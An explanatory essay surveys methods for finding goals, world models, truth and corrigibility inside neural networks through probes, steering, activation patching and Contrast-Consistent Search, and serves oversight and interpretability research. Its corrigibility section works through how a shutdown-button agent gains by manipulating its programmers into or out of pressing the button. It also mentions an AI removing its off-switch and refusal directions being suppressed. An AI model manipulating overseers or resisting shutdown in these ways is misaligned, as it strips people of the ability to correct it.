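# Finding goals, world models and corrigibility inside neural networks without tracing circuits

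## What is being looked for, and how a search of activations works

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a trained neural network between its input and its output. Much of it starts with small parts of the network and builds up from them. Another approach starts with a high-level property that people can already name, such as the network's goal, its model of its surroundings or its readiness to accept correction, and searches the network's internal numbers for whatever matches. The main motive is safety, because developers who only watch how an AI system behaves may miss a bad goal if behaving well serves that goal for a time. In *Internal Target Information for AI Oversight*, Paul Colognese argues that a system that selects actions to reach a target must hold some information about the target before reaching it, so an overseer who could read that information could intervene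 in time. Colognese also expected this information to be extremely hard to detect and interpret in an arbitrary neural network.

### Layers, activations and two ways of studying them

A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The activations are the numbers a layer computes for a particular input. They change with the input, so what a search of them can find depends largely on which inputs are used.

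Most language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that the layers then refine. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes the residual stream as the model's running state for a token. Each layer reads from this stream and adds to it, a description that researchers usually credit to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). In a large model, the stream holds thousands of numbers per token.

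Circuit analysis explains a model's answer by tracing which components compute it and how they connect. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state containing Dallas. It describes the computation in terms of features, which are patterns of activation that stand for something. Features for "Dallas" lead to features for "Texas", which combine with features for "capital" to give "Austin". *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, which replaces parts of the model with a more readable stand-in and graphs the computational steps on one prompt. The work is slow; *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* cites an estimate of about two hours per prompt for an experienced tracer.

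In a top-down search, the researcher would skip the graph and instead collect a few hundred prompts about cities, label each with its state, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the state from them. If the classifier succeeds on new prompts, information about the state is present at that layer. This result would not show how the information got there or whether the model relies on it to reach "Austin". In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) describe the two approaches as inverses, because one works from components to their roles and the other from a role to the components that fill it. They also note that the second approach can find only concepts that somebody thought to define and label.

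### Goals, world models and corrigibility

A goal representation is internal information about a target outcome that the network uses to choose between actions. *High Level Interpretability*, a companion to Colognese's post, defines an internal objective in nearly the same way, as the criterion an agent's action-selection mechanism uses to pick actions that lead to the target. In a chess engine, that criterion is the function that scores positions. The definition of a goal representation specifies how the information is used because a network may also contain information about outcomes that are not its own goals, such as what a chess program's opponent is trying to achieve.

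A world model is internal information about the state of the environment and how it changes, including what causes what. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) gives a testable definition of the part about states, illustrated with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, the network receives camera images of it, and the candidate world model is a simplified floor plan with the robot's position marked. The network contains that model if some simple function, usually a linear one, maps its activations to the right place on the plan. The definition also requires that no equally simple function can recover the plan directly from the camera image, because the network would then have learned nothing by representing it. Nor can such a function recover the plan from the network's output, because the task itself would then have forced the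 network to represent it. This definition leaves out the effects of actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) makes them central, defining a world model as something that predicts how an environment evolves and how that depends on what the agent does. A network could hold an accurate floor plan and still be unable to predict where the robot ends up if it turns left.

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown by those responsible for it. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked for at least four things:

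- The system tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not manipulate or deceive them.
- It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the breakage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

Soares and colleagues expected systems to do the opposite of all this by default, because a system will usually achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps running and keeps that goal. They studied a simple agent with a shutdown button. The agent earns its normal payoff if nobody presses the button and a separate payoff for shutting down if somebody does. Some invented numbers show the problem. Suppose the normal payoff is 10, the shutdown payoff is 4, and the chance of a press is one half. The agent then expects 7. If it can give up 1 unit of its normal payoff to talk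 the programmers out of pressing, and so cut the chance to one in ten, it expects 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 4 = 8.5, so it does better by manipulating them. If the shutdown payoff is 20 instead, the agent does better by provoking a press. Giving up the same 1 unit to make a press 90% likely brings 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 20 = 18.9, against 15 for doing nothing. With a shutdown payoff of 10, the agent gains from neither kind of manipulation. Soares and colleagues proved both failures in general form for agents that have such manipulative actions available, and they reported that no proposal they had examined met all their requirements.

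In that toy agent, one adjustable number governs how the agent treats its button. The phrase "corrigibility setting" implies a similar hypothesis about trained networks, that some compact quantity inside the network determines how it responds to correction and that a researcher could find and increase it. The definition doesn't require this, since its four conditions describe behavior. Nayebi (2026) designed an agent with a separate component for deference, but that component exists because the designer put it there. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) instead treats corrigibility as a property of the goal itself, which people can update through proper channels, so there may be nothing separate from the goal to find. A network might also learn the four behaviors separately in training, with little in common between them. These possibilities predict different experimental results. If there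 is a single setting, an intervention that makes a model accept shutdown should also make it more likely to report a broken off-switch.

### The tools

A probe is a small classifier or regressor that a researcher trains to predict a property from a network's activations. The network itself stays as it is. The logistic probe is a common kind. Write h for the activations, w for a list of weights of the same length, and b for a constant:

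p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w·h is the sum of the products of matching entries in w and h, and p is the probe's estimated probability that the property is present. Training adjusts w and b so that p matches the labels as closely as possible.

A contrast direction takes no such fitting. The researcher averages the activations over inputs that have some property, averages them over inputs that lack it, and subtracts:

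v = (mean of h with the property) − (mean of h without it)

Steering then adds this direction to the activations while the network runs, replacing h with h + αv. The size of α sets the strength of the push, and a negative α reverses it. A direction that controls a behaviour may not be the only thing that produces it. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, edited the weights of five language models to suppress a contrast direction for refusing harmful requests, which cut the average refusal rate from 90% to 6%. Supervised fine-tuning on a general dataset then brought the rate back up to 61%, while leaving the edit almost unchanged.

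Activation patching replaces activations from one run with those from another, to test whether they affect the output. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts. "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads a model to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads it to "Rome". The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and one token overwritten by its counterpart from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. A common score is

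(m_patched − m_Colosseum) / (m_Eiffel − m_Colosseum)

where m is a number that captures the behaviour, such as the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If m is 4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −2 in the Colosseum run and 2.5 after the patch, the patch score is 4.5 / 6 = 0.75. By the reading in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a score near 1 means that the patch recovers most of the behaviour and a score near 0 that it does little, and the evidence is better when patches of unrelated states serve as a control. Each layer and position takes another full run of the model, which makes exhaustive patching expensive in large networks, as *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) points out. A probe is a cheap way of deciding where to patch first.

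Linear probes and contrast directions both rely on the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents a feature as a direction in the space of its activations, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of pictures of different cats, which all score high on directions for "furriness" and "pointy-earedness", so their activations end up near one another.

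How far to trust the hypothesis depends on the version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong form, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form is false. Some language models, for instance, represent the days of the week on a circle rather than a line, so that Sunday is next to Monday. The weak form is well supported, but it guarantees very little to someone looking for a goal, because finding that one model represents gender or sentiment linearly is no evidence of how another represents its objective. The survey also distinguishes the claim that a linear probe can measure a concept from the claim that adding a vector can change it.

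### An example with two activations

In a hypothetical example, an agent walks through mazes that each hold a piece of cheese and a red gem. The agent receives an instruction to fetch one or the other. One of its layers has only two activations, and a researcher records them in six runs, three for each instruction.

| Instruction | Activations h | Score v·h |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | (4, 1) | 11 |
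| Cheese | (5, 3) | 12 |
| Cheese | (6, 2) | 16 |
| Gem | (1, 2) | 1 |
| Gem | (2, 4) | 2 |
| Gem | (3, 3) | 6 |

The cheese runs average (5, 2) and the gem runs average (2, 3), so the contrast direction is v = (5, 2) − (2, 3) = (3, −1). Multiplying each activation by v gives the scores in the last column. The point halfway between the two averages, (3.5, 2.5), has a score of 8. With 8 as the dividing line, all six runs fall on the correct side.

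In a seventh run the researcher does not know the instruction and records (4, 3). The score is 3 × 4 − 3 = 9, just above the line, so the guess is "cheese". A logistic probe with w = v and b = −8 would put the probability at 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. (A fitted probe could settle on a somewhat different direction, because it tries to separate the labels and has no reason to join the averages.)

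Steering with α = −0.5 changes the activations to (4, 3) − 0.5 × (3, −1) = (2.5, 3.5). The score falls to 4, and the same probe gives "cheese" a probability of about 0.02. With α = −1, the score would drop to −1, lower than in any recorded gem run, and the network would then be working with activations it may never produce by itself.

Adding αv shifts the score by 10α whatever the rest of the network does, so the changed reading does not show that the intervention succeeded. The test is whether the agent then walks to the gem.

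### When the goal never varies

If the agent is instead trained on cheese alone, without instructions, it heads for the cheese in every maze. The researcher wants to know whether the two activations contain anything like "the target is the cheese", but cannot compute a contrast direction because there are no gem runs to subtract. A logistic probe is worse because it appears to work. With w = 0 and b = 10, it gives "cheese" a probability of 0.99995 on every input, so it is always right even though it ignores the activations.

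Colognese's distinction between static and retargetable objectives shows when a search of activations can miss a target. A thermostat with a fixed target of 20 degrees can run on two units, one computing max(0, 20 − T) and the other max(0, T − 20), where T is the room temperature. The heating comes on if the first is larger, and the cooling comes on if the second is larger. The activations are (3, 0) at 17 degrees and (0, 3) at 23 degrees, so they vary with the room temperature, while the target of 20 is a constant among the weights. Colognese suggests reverse engineering for this case. Someone who works out the wiring can read off the target, though it may be stored on a different scale. For example, doubling everything that goes into the two units and halving everything that comes out leaves the thermostat's behaviour unchanged but makes the stored constant 40. A retargetable thermostat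 takes its target as a second input, so the target is an activation that differs between runs, and a probe could find it.

Agents that plan are a mixed case. Colognese places a planner's target in its evaluation function, the part that scores the outcomes of possible plans. For example, a maze agent might score an outcome as minus the number of rows and columns between the mouse and a yellow star. With the mouse at (2, 3) and the star at (6, 5), the score is −(4 + 2) = −6. The star's position changes from maze to maze, so a probe can recover it. But the function's weights make it measure distance to the star rather than to a gem elsewhere, and this is the same in every maze. If the weights that handle the two objects' coordinates were swapped, the agent would head for the gem, with its model of the maze intact.

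*High Level Interpretability* similarly distinguishes information about the current situation from everything else that an objective contains, and this distinction limited what its experiments could show. Probes recovered the cheese's position better from the later layers of a cheese-seeking network than from comparison networks, which is a usable clue to the goal. The paper found that the same method was useless for a network trained to go to the top-right corner of the maze, because all the networks represented that location.

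Researchers therefore need another source of contrast to find a goal that training has fixed. They can compare models, such as one trained to reach cheese and one trained to reach gems. They can compare checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different points in training. Or they can use one model and vary the situation, comparing mazes where an order forbids taking the cheese with mazes where there is no such order.

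Each of these comparisons can mislead. Two networks trained separately may use different coordinates, and if one agent's first activation does the job of the other's second, subtracting their averages gives a meaningless result. Checkpoints of one model are easier to line up, but the difference between them includes everything else that training changed. A contrast between situations may only detect the situation itself. For example, a direction that represents "there is an order here" would also separate the two sets of mazes.

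### Decodable, causally used, and the system's actual goal

Suppose that, in the agent that takes instructions, v also separates cheese runs from gem runs in new mazes. The goal is then decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it from the activations, but the network may not use the activations the probe reads. Li and colleagues point out that the activations may have two parts, one that contains the world model and another that is the only part later layers use. In the maze agent, a third activation might also vary with the instruction, and the later layers might depend on that one alone. The probe on the first two would still be right every time, but steering them would flip the probe's output without changing the agent's path. Sharkey and colleagues therefore want researchers to use probes only to generate hypotheses, which causal interventions or other methods then have to confirm.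 Probes can also pick up spurious correlations when there are thousands of activations to choose from, which is why researchers use controls.

A representation is causally used if changing it changes behaviour in the way you would expect from its supposed meaning. If steering with −0.5v makes the agent bump into walls, the direction v affects behaviour, but that doesn't show that it represents the goal.

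Even if the agent does walk to the gem, that does not show that v represents the system's actual goal. The direction might stand for "the gem is the target", or merely for "the instruction mentioned the gem". An agent built to please its instructor would also act on the second, but only as a means of pleasing the instructor. *High Level Interpretability* reports that its criteria cannot yet distinguish an objective from other information that feeds into action selection, such as parts of the world model. Its method also cannot distinguish an agent that seeks the cheese from one that avoids it, because both must represent the cheese's location.

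To tell such candidates apart, researchers need situations in which they lead to different actions. One could instruct the agent to fetch the gem and then, halfway through the maze, show it that the instructor would now rather have the cheese. An agent that has taken on the gem as its goal will keep heading for the gem, while one that aims to please the instructor will turn back for the cheese. A researcher who had taken the gem to be the second agent's goal would have predicted its path correctly in every earlier maze despite being wrong about the goal.

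## The case that goals and concepts can be found by direct search

Some researchers think that searching a network's internals could let developers control the system's goals, as well as warn an overseer. Many proposals for making AI systems safe consist of an elaborate training scheme and a remark that good interpretability tools would make it work better. Wentworth (2022) argued in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that with tools that good, developers could drop the scheme and set the system's goal by hand. Wentworth called this strategy "Just Retarget the Search".

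### Retargeting the search

The strategy depends on two assumptions. The first is that the trained network contains a general-purpose search process, which takes a description of almost any goal and returns a plan for reaching it. A route planner that accepts any start and destination is a small example. The second is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that any capable learner would arrive at most of the concepts people use by learning about the same world. If so, a network that has learned enough about people would have a concept of what its user intends, even if it does not act on it.

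Given both, a developer would find the concept, find the search process, and rewire the search to aim at the concept. Wentworth expected complications. The developer might have to build the target from several of the network's concepts, because no single one matches it. The developer might also have to start rewiring during training and do it repeatedly, since a half-formed search could already be aimed at something bad. Wentworth guessed that "what the user intends" would be easier to express than "human values".

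Training can leave a system with a goal other than the one its developers meant to reward. This is called the inner alignment problem. Setting the goal directly would remove that problem, but developers would still have to choose the right target. Wentworth did not consider the method robust enough for a superintelligence, where a small error could be disastrous. Wentworth guessed that a network without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous, but that would offer little reassurance if such a system turned out to be highly capable.

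### Why training might produce a general-purpose search

Wentworth later explained why training might produce such a process. Part of his argument is that planning breaks down into smaller problems. A route from Los Angeles to Seattle might go through Sacramento, and getting to Sacramento is another routing problem. The same procedure can solve it if it accepts Sacramento as a destination. A network that plans many steps ahead therefore benefits from a planner that takes any goal as input, even if the network's final goal is the same on every run.

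The thermostat's fixed target never appears in its activations, but subgoals change from moment to moment, so a network that plans recursively must hold them as activations, where a probe could find them. If the network also passes its final goal to the planner in the same format, a probe could read that too. But the recursion argument doesn't require this, because the final goal could stay in the weights and only generate the subgoals.

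Search also needs shortcuts, because no network can examine every possible plan. In the discussion beneath Wentworth's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that efficient systems would rely on shortcuts tuned to one goal, which would be no use for another. Wentworth answered that a system can generate shortcuts for almost any goal by ignoring some of the constraints. For example, a mouse in a maze can ignore the walls and calculate the straight-line distance to the cheese. If the cheese is three columns and four rows away, that distance is 5, so no real route is shorter. The same calculation works if the goal is a gem in another corner.

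Wentworth also pointed to people, who take up new objectives all the time. One colleague's job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, setting moderation policies for a website and shipping books abroad in time for Christmas. Shah replied that some part of a person must decide which task to take up, and asked whether the plan was to remove that part. Wentworth planned to retarget only the outermost call to the search, which starts the planning, and leave the calls for subproblems unchanged. Shah accepted that a network could be built this way but still expected trained systems to be tuned mainly to their domains.

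Wentworth's example of the job shows only that people can swap subgoals, because they usually take on a task for some further reason, such as a salary. His argument requires an outermost goal that somebody could swap. The example is no evidence that people have one, and some researchers doubt that trained networks do.

### Scanning for the properties of a goal

*High Level Interpretability*, by Colognese and Jozdien, proposes a plan for finding goals, meant to cover systems that run on rules of thumb as well as those that search explicitly. It aims to list the properties that any internal objective must have and develop methods for scanning a network for whatever has them. Researchers could rule out a candidate that lacks any of these properties, but to conclude that a candidate is an objective, they would need a list of properties that only objectives have.

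The initial list had two requirements. An objective has to contain information about the target outcome and, in a complex environment, probably about the current situation too. The part of the network that selects actions also has to use this information. Colognese and Jozdien gave the example of an AI system trying to remove its off-switch, which would normally need to keep track of where the switch is and how people guard it. An overseer who found that the system used this information to choose actions would have reason to worry, although a system protecting the switch would track the same things.

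The requirement that action selection uses the information would rule out the most candidates, but Colognese and Jozdien had no way to test it. They could not find the part of their maze networks that selects actions, so they assumed it was in the middle or later layers. They had also described a probe's score as a stand-in for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. They withdrew that description after a reader pointed out that processing an image cannot add information about what is in it. The raw picture of a maze contains at least as much information about the cheese as any later layer. A probe measures how much of that information is in a form that a simple classifier can use.

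### Reading the world model first

Another optimistic proposal is to read the world model first, because it should be the easiest part of an agent to decipher. Many parts of a capable agent would need to use it, including the planner, the habits and whatever scores the outcomes, so its contents would need a consistent format, just as programs that share a database need to store dates in the same way. A researcher who worked out the format could read the whole model. Goals and habits don't need a common format, since each only has to produce the right output, so a researcher might have to decipher them one by one. If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, the concepts in the world model should also be familiar to humans.

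Developers who could read an AI system's world model could train the system on the state of the world as that model represents it, rather than on a measurement the system could fake. They could also keep the world model, discard the rest of the agent, and train a new decision-making part on top.

The argument works only if the world model is a single shared store, and the evidence for that in language models is mixed. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the model talked about the tower as if it were there, but didn't mention the tower when talking about Rome. If the model had a single shared store, the edit should have changed what it said about both. Advocates answer that a unified world model may become useful only in more capable systems.

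Even a fully readable world model would not reveal a network's goal. For example, a network could have an accurate concept of corrigibility and use it to predict how other systems behave without being corrigible itself.

### Searching for a concept by its shape

A supervised probe for a network's goal needs labelled examples, which nobody can provide without already knowing the goal. In *Searching for a Model's Concepts by Their Shape* (2023), Hänni and five collaborators proposed using the relations between concepts instead of labels. The researcher expresses the relations a concept must satisfy as a loss, a number that measures how badly a candidate feature violates them, and then searches the network for a feature that makes the loss small.

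Hänni compares this to Ramsification, a philosophical method for giving meaning to the new terms in a theory. If the theory is that electrons have charge and that electrons cause lightning, then "electron" and "charge" mean whatever makes those statements as nearly true as possible. Some contrived meaning will usually fit, so Hänni proposes considering only features that a trained network has learned because they were useful. In practice, nobody has a complete list of a network's features, so researchers use linear probes, which search every direction in the activations, including directions that the network never uses.

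### Contrast-Consistent Search

Truth is the main example of a concept to search for in this way. Either a statement or its negation is true, but not both. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) uses this constraint, without any labels, to look for knowledge inside a language model, as distinct from what the model outputs. The method is called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS).

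CCS turns each yes-no question into two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both, and the researcher records the activations at the last token. The most obvious difference between them is the final word. To remove it, the researcher subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". A logistic probe then assigns each text a probability of being true, p₊ for the "Yes" text and p₋ for the "No" text. Training adjusts the probe to minimise this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

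[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence term, which is zero when the smaller of them is 0. Suppose that a probe assigns 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.2 to "No". The consistency term is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.2² = 0.04, so the loss is 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of p₊ and 1 − p₋, which is 0.85, or "Yes". Other pairs of probabilities do worse:

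| p₊ | p₋ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

The loss needs both terms, as the second and third rows show. A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, and on the confidence term alone by answering 0 to everything.

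The loss stays the same if p₊ and p₋ are swapped, so a probe with every answer backwards scores as well as one with every answer right. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading gave the higher accuracy. They noted that conjunctions could in principle identify the correct reading without labels, because joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, and this rule fails if every answer is reversed.

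They tested CCS on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and common-sense reasoning. The main comparison was with the model's own answers, adjusted so that each of the two options came up half the time. They left a sixth model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on most of the datasets. Accuracies are in per cent:

| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Top principal component | Probe trained with labels |
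|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 65.7 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 60.8 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| Mean | 67.2 | 71.2 | 70.1 | 83.7 |

CCS beat the models' own answers by 4 percentage points on average without using any labels, and its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the prompt. The gain is uneven, with T5 alone accounting for more than half of it. More importantly, the top principal component achieved nearly three quarters of the gain without using either term of the loss. Burns and colleagues obtained this component by applying principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most, to the differences between the paired activations. They took its success as a sign that truth is a prominent feature and so easy to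 find. The result also suggests that the logical constraints contributed little.

The result closest to their aim used prompts that began with a series of wrongly answered questions. These prompts cut the accuracy of UnifiedQA's own answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The difference could be knowledge that the model has but does not output. But the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop, because Burns and colleagues noticed that the model behaved similarly when the opening questions were answered correctly.

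### Features unrelated to truth satisfy the same loss

CCS rests on the claim that few features other than truth satisfy its constraints. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, including Shah, proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies those constraints perfectly.

The proof builds a probe from any property of the question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters. The probe sets p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if the question has the property, and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 if it doesn't. The two values always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. "Are cats birds?" has twelve letters, so this probe wrongly answers "Yes" with complete confidence and no loss.

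A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. It takes any probe and any other way of answering the questions, and replaces each of the probe's probabilities p with 1 − p wherever the two disagree. This changes the pair (0.9, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.8) and the answer from 0.85 to 0.15, but the consistency term stays at 0.01. The original confidence term would change, because it rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues corrected this asymmetry, and with the corrected term the whole loss stays the same, so a low loss is no evidence that a probe's answers are true.

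The theorems show that such probes exist, but CCS could still work if a linear probe cannot express them or training never finds them. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by adding distractors to the prompts. In the simplest test, each prompt asked whether a film review was positive or negative, and a random half of the prompts ended with "Banana" and the other half with "Shed". On the activations of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, accuracy at judging the reviews fell to chance (50%). Many of the CCS probes instead distinguished "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. PCA and k-means, a standard clustering method, also picked out the random word.

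A linear probe can do this only if the network represents the combination of label and random word along a direction of its own. Both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so a probe that detected only "Banana" would assign the same probability to both and have a high loss. The probe has to assign a high probability to "positive" with "Banana" and to "negative" with "Shed". The intended solution has the same form, since it matches "positive" with a positive review and "negative" with a negative one. Subtracting the averages for the two labels does not remove the distractor, because the distractor depends on the combination of label and word.

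Real data is unlikely to contain random inserted words, so another experiment inserted an opinion instead. The prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone agrees with, then said she thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. The probes recovered Alice's opinion but not the review's actual sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues noted a simpler explanation, that the probes may only detect whether the word given as Alice's opinion matches the label at the end of the prompt.

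That explanation does not work for a subtler version, in which Alice gives no opinion on the final question. The task was to choose the topic of a text, and the examples in the prompt showed Alice, an anti-capitalist, giving a wrong answer whenever the topic was a company. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the answer Alice would have given when the topic was a company, but did well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. PCA and k-means mostly still gave the right answer.

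The random words affected the probes less on a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, and Alice's opinion had to be repeated several times before the probes tracked it. On the topic dataset, some of the Chinchilla probes also found the correct answer despite the random words, because it was the more prominent feature. The prominence of a feature in the activations explains each of these results better than the logic of truth does.

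### Whether more constraints would help

The natural reply is that negation is a weak constraint and that stronger ones would exclude the impostors. Burns made a version of this argument a year earlier, in a companion post to the CCS paper (2022). Burns did not claim that CCS could separate what a model believes from what a human would say, and guessed that the models of the time might represent only what a human would say. A more capable model might represent both, but Burns expected it to have few truth-like features, since it would have little use for computing, say, what Bill Gates would think of every statement it reads. Researchers could find one such feature, search for another that is uncorrelated with it, and repeat until they had found them all. A little extra information would then identify the model's own beliefs.

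Hänni suggests candidates for the stronger constraints. A truth feature should satisfy every rule of inference as well as negation. If it marks "A" and "A implies B" as true, it should also mark "B" as true. A probability feature should satisfy the probability axioms. Such constraints would exclude "Banana", because the random word at the end of a prompt doesn't affect whether B follows from A.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that better constraints could remove trivial distractors, but they doubt that constraints could isolate the model's own beliefs. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and a consistent person's beliefs satisfy the same rules of logic as the model's own. On this view, there are many truth-like features, and no consistency test can pick out the right one. Neither camp had counted these features,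 but the test would fail even if there were only two equally consistent sets of beliefs.

Later work mainly addresses the practical side of the dispute. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to the normalisation step. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within the pairs, which is the wording, and CCS then relies on the next most prominent difference being knowledge. The paper proposes normalising clusters of similar activations separately, which also removes any distractor that defines the clusters. However, if the clusters followed the correct answers instead of a distractor, this step would remove the information that distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones.

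*Unsupervised Elicitation*, by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, gave the optimists their best result by using a different kind of constraint. It had a model label a dataset and searched for the set of labels that scored best on logical consistency and mutual predictability. Logical consistency forbids marking two different answers to the same maths problem as correct. Mutual predictability measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. Models fine-tuned on these labels matched models trained on the datasets' own labels in tests of mathematics, common misconceptions and helpfulness. This approach uses the model's predictions rather than searching its activations, but it shows that consistency can recover a useful concept without labels. The method recovers only concepts already prominent in the model, and did no better than chance when the desired concept was an arbitrary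 preference for poems about the sun.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested CCS and its successors on harder data in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They added features unrelated to correctness, such as flattery, punctuation and tense, to solutions of maths problems. Performance fell most for the most prominent features. On political statements, most methods recovered a statement's political leaning even when the prompt asked whether it was true. A method in which a model repeatedly learns from its own labels ended up marking every liberal answer to a political question as correct.

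Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies for the prominence problem. One trained a probe on the CCS loss together with labels from an easy task, and the other combined many probes. Both helped sometimes, but not reliably. The researchers did not test richer rules of logic like Hänni's, so the idea that more constraints would solve the problem remains largely untested.

### What constraints would single out a goal

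Searching for a goal requires different constraints from searching for truth. Hänni suggests starting with the theory of rational preference. If a network assigns a utility to every outcome, the utility of a gamble should be the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A researcher could search for a feature that satisfies this constraint.

Hänni points out that the expected value of any quantity passes this test. In a maze, an even gamble between a 10-step route and a 20-step route has an expected length of 15 steps, so "number of steps" qualifies as a utility whether or not the agent cares about it. Hänni suggests prompting or fine-tuning the network to make its preferences more prominent. That would help only if nothing else became even more prominent, and this assumption failed for CCS.

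Hänni's constraint for locating search is more specific to agents. If a system plans by comparing options and taking the best one, the value of its current situation should equal the highest value among the options. With options worth 3, 7 and 5, the situation is worth 7. Most quantities fail this test. The number of steps left on a route fails because an agent that prefers short routes and can choose between 12, 16 and 20 steps will need 12, the lowest of the three. But a chess program's estimate of its opponent's prospects could pass, because the opponent also picks the best available move. The search could therefore find the goals of an agent the system is simulating instead of the system's own, just as a search for beliefs could find simulated beliefs.

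Tying the value to the network's own behaviour would rule out a feature that represents the opponent's value. The network must take the option with the highest value, and steering that raises another option's value must change its choice. A feature that met both constraints would come close to the definition of a goal representation and would be much better evidence than a low CCS loss. The researcher still wouldn't know what the value depends on, so they would also need a test like the one that separates an agent that wants the gem from one that wants to please its instructor.

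Hänni's most ambitious suggestion, which the post calls hyperoptimistic, is to search for beliefs and goals together, as a pair of features that jointly explain the agent's choice of actions. Many pairs could explain the same action. An agent may walk past a piece of cheese because it doesn't want cheese, or because it wants cheese but believes this piece is poisoned. To tell these explanations apart, the researcher needs to identify the belief from independent evidence, for example by showing the agent that the cheese is safe and checking that the supposed belief changes. Hänni and collaborators had run none of these searches for preferences or goals when they proposed them.

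## The case that there is no separate goal to find

Retargeting the search and Hänni's constraints both assume that a trained network's goal is separate enough from its other workings to locate. Sceptics doubt this for different reasons. Efficient training may mix the goal into every shortcut the network uses, "search" may be too loosely defined to look for, and a goal may be only a description that helps an observer predict the system.

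### Goals mixed into the shortcuts

In the discussion beneath Wentworth's post, Shah gave two main reasons for doubting that capable networks run a general-purpose search. The first was that this is a very specific claim about how intelligence works, so it starts with a low probability, and people know too little about the subject to raise it much. The second was that a network limited to 10¹⁵ operations cannot compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten, or even a million, but then its success depends mostly on proposing good plans, and changing the criterion for choosing among them does not improve the proposals.

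As an invented example, suppose that the quality of proposed plans follows a bell curve. The best of 100 random proposals will then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of a million about 4.9. If a retargeted network's proposals are on average five standard deviations worse for the new goal than those of a network trained for that goal, it needs more than a million candidates to match the trained network's average plan.

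Another participant in the discussion used the chess engine Stockfish as an example. Stockfish looks ahead through possible moves, which would work for any target, but it uses fast estimates of who is winning to decide which moves to examine. It can also consult endgame tables, which list the outcomes of positions with few pieces left. If its target became keeping as many pawns as possible until move 40, the estimates would direct the search to the wrong moves and the tables would be useless. The participant expected such losses to multiply, leaving a retargeted system far behind specialised competitors.

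Wentworth's replies about subgoals and relaxed constraints suggest that some shortcuts would still work after the goal changed. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022) gives the example that nearly any plan for a long trip involves booking a flight and getting to the airport, whatever the destination. Defenders of retargeting added that a system too specialised to take on new goals would not be the kind of general AI that worried them. The Stockfish advocate answered that general systems also pursue some goals better than others. People, for example, could devote themselves to building large iron cubes, but they are much better at seeking status.

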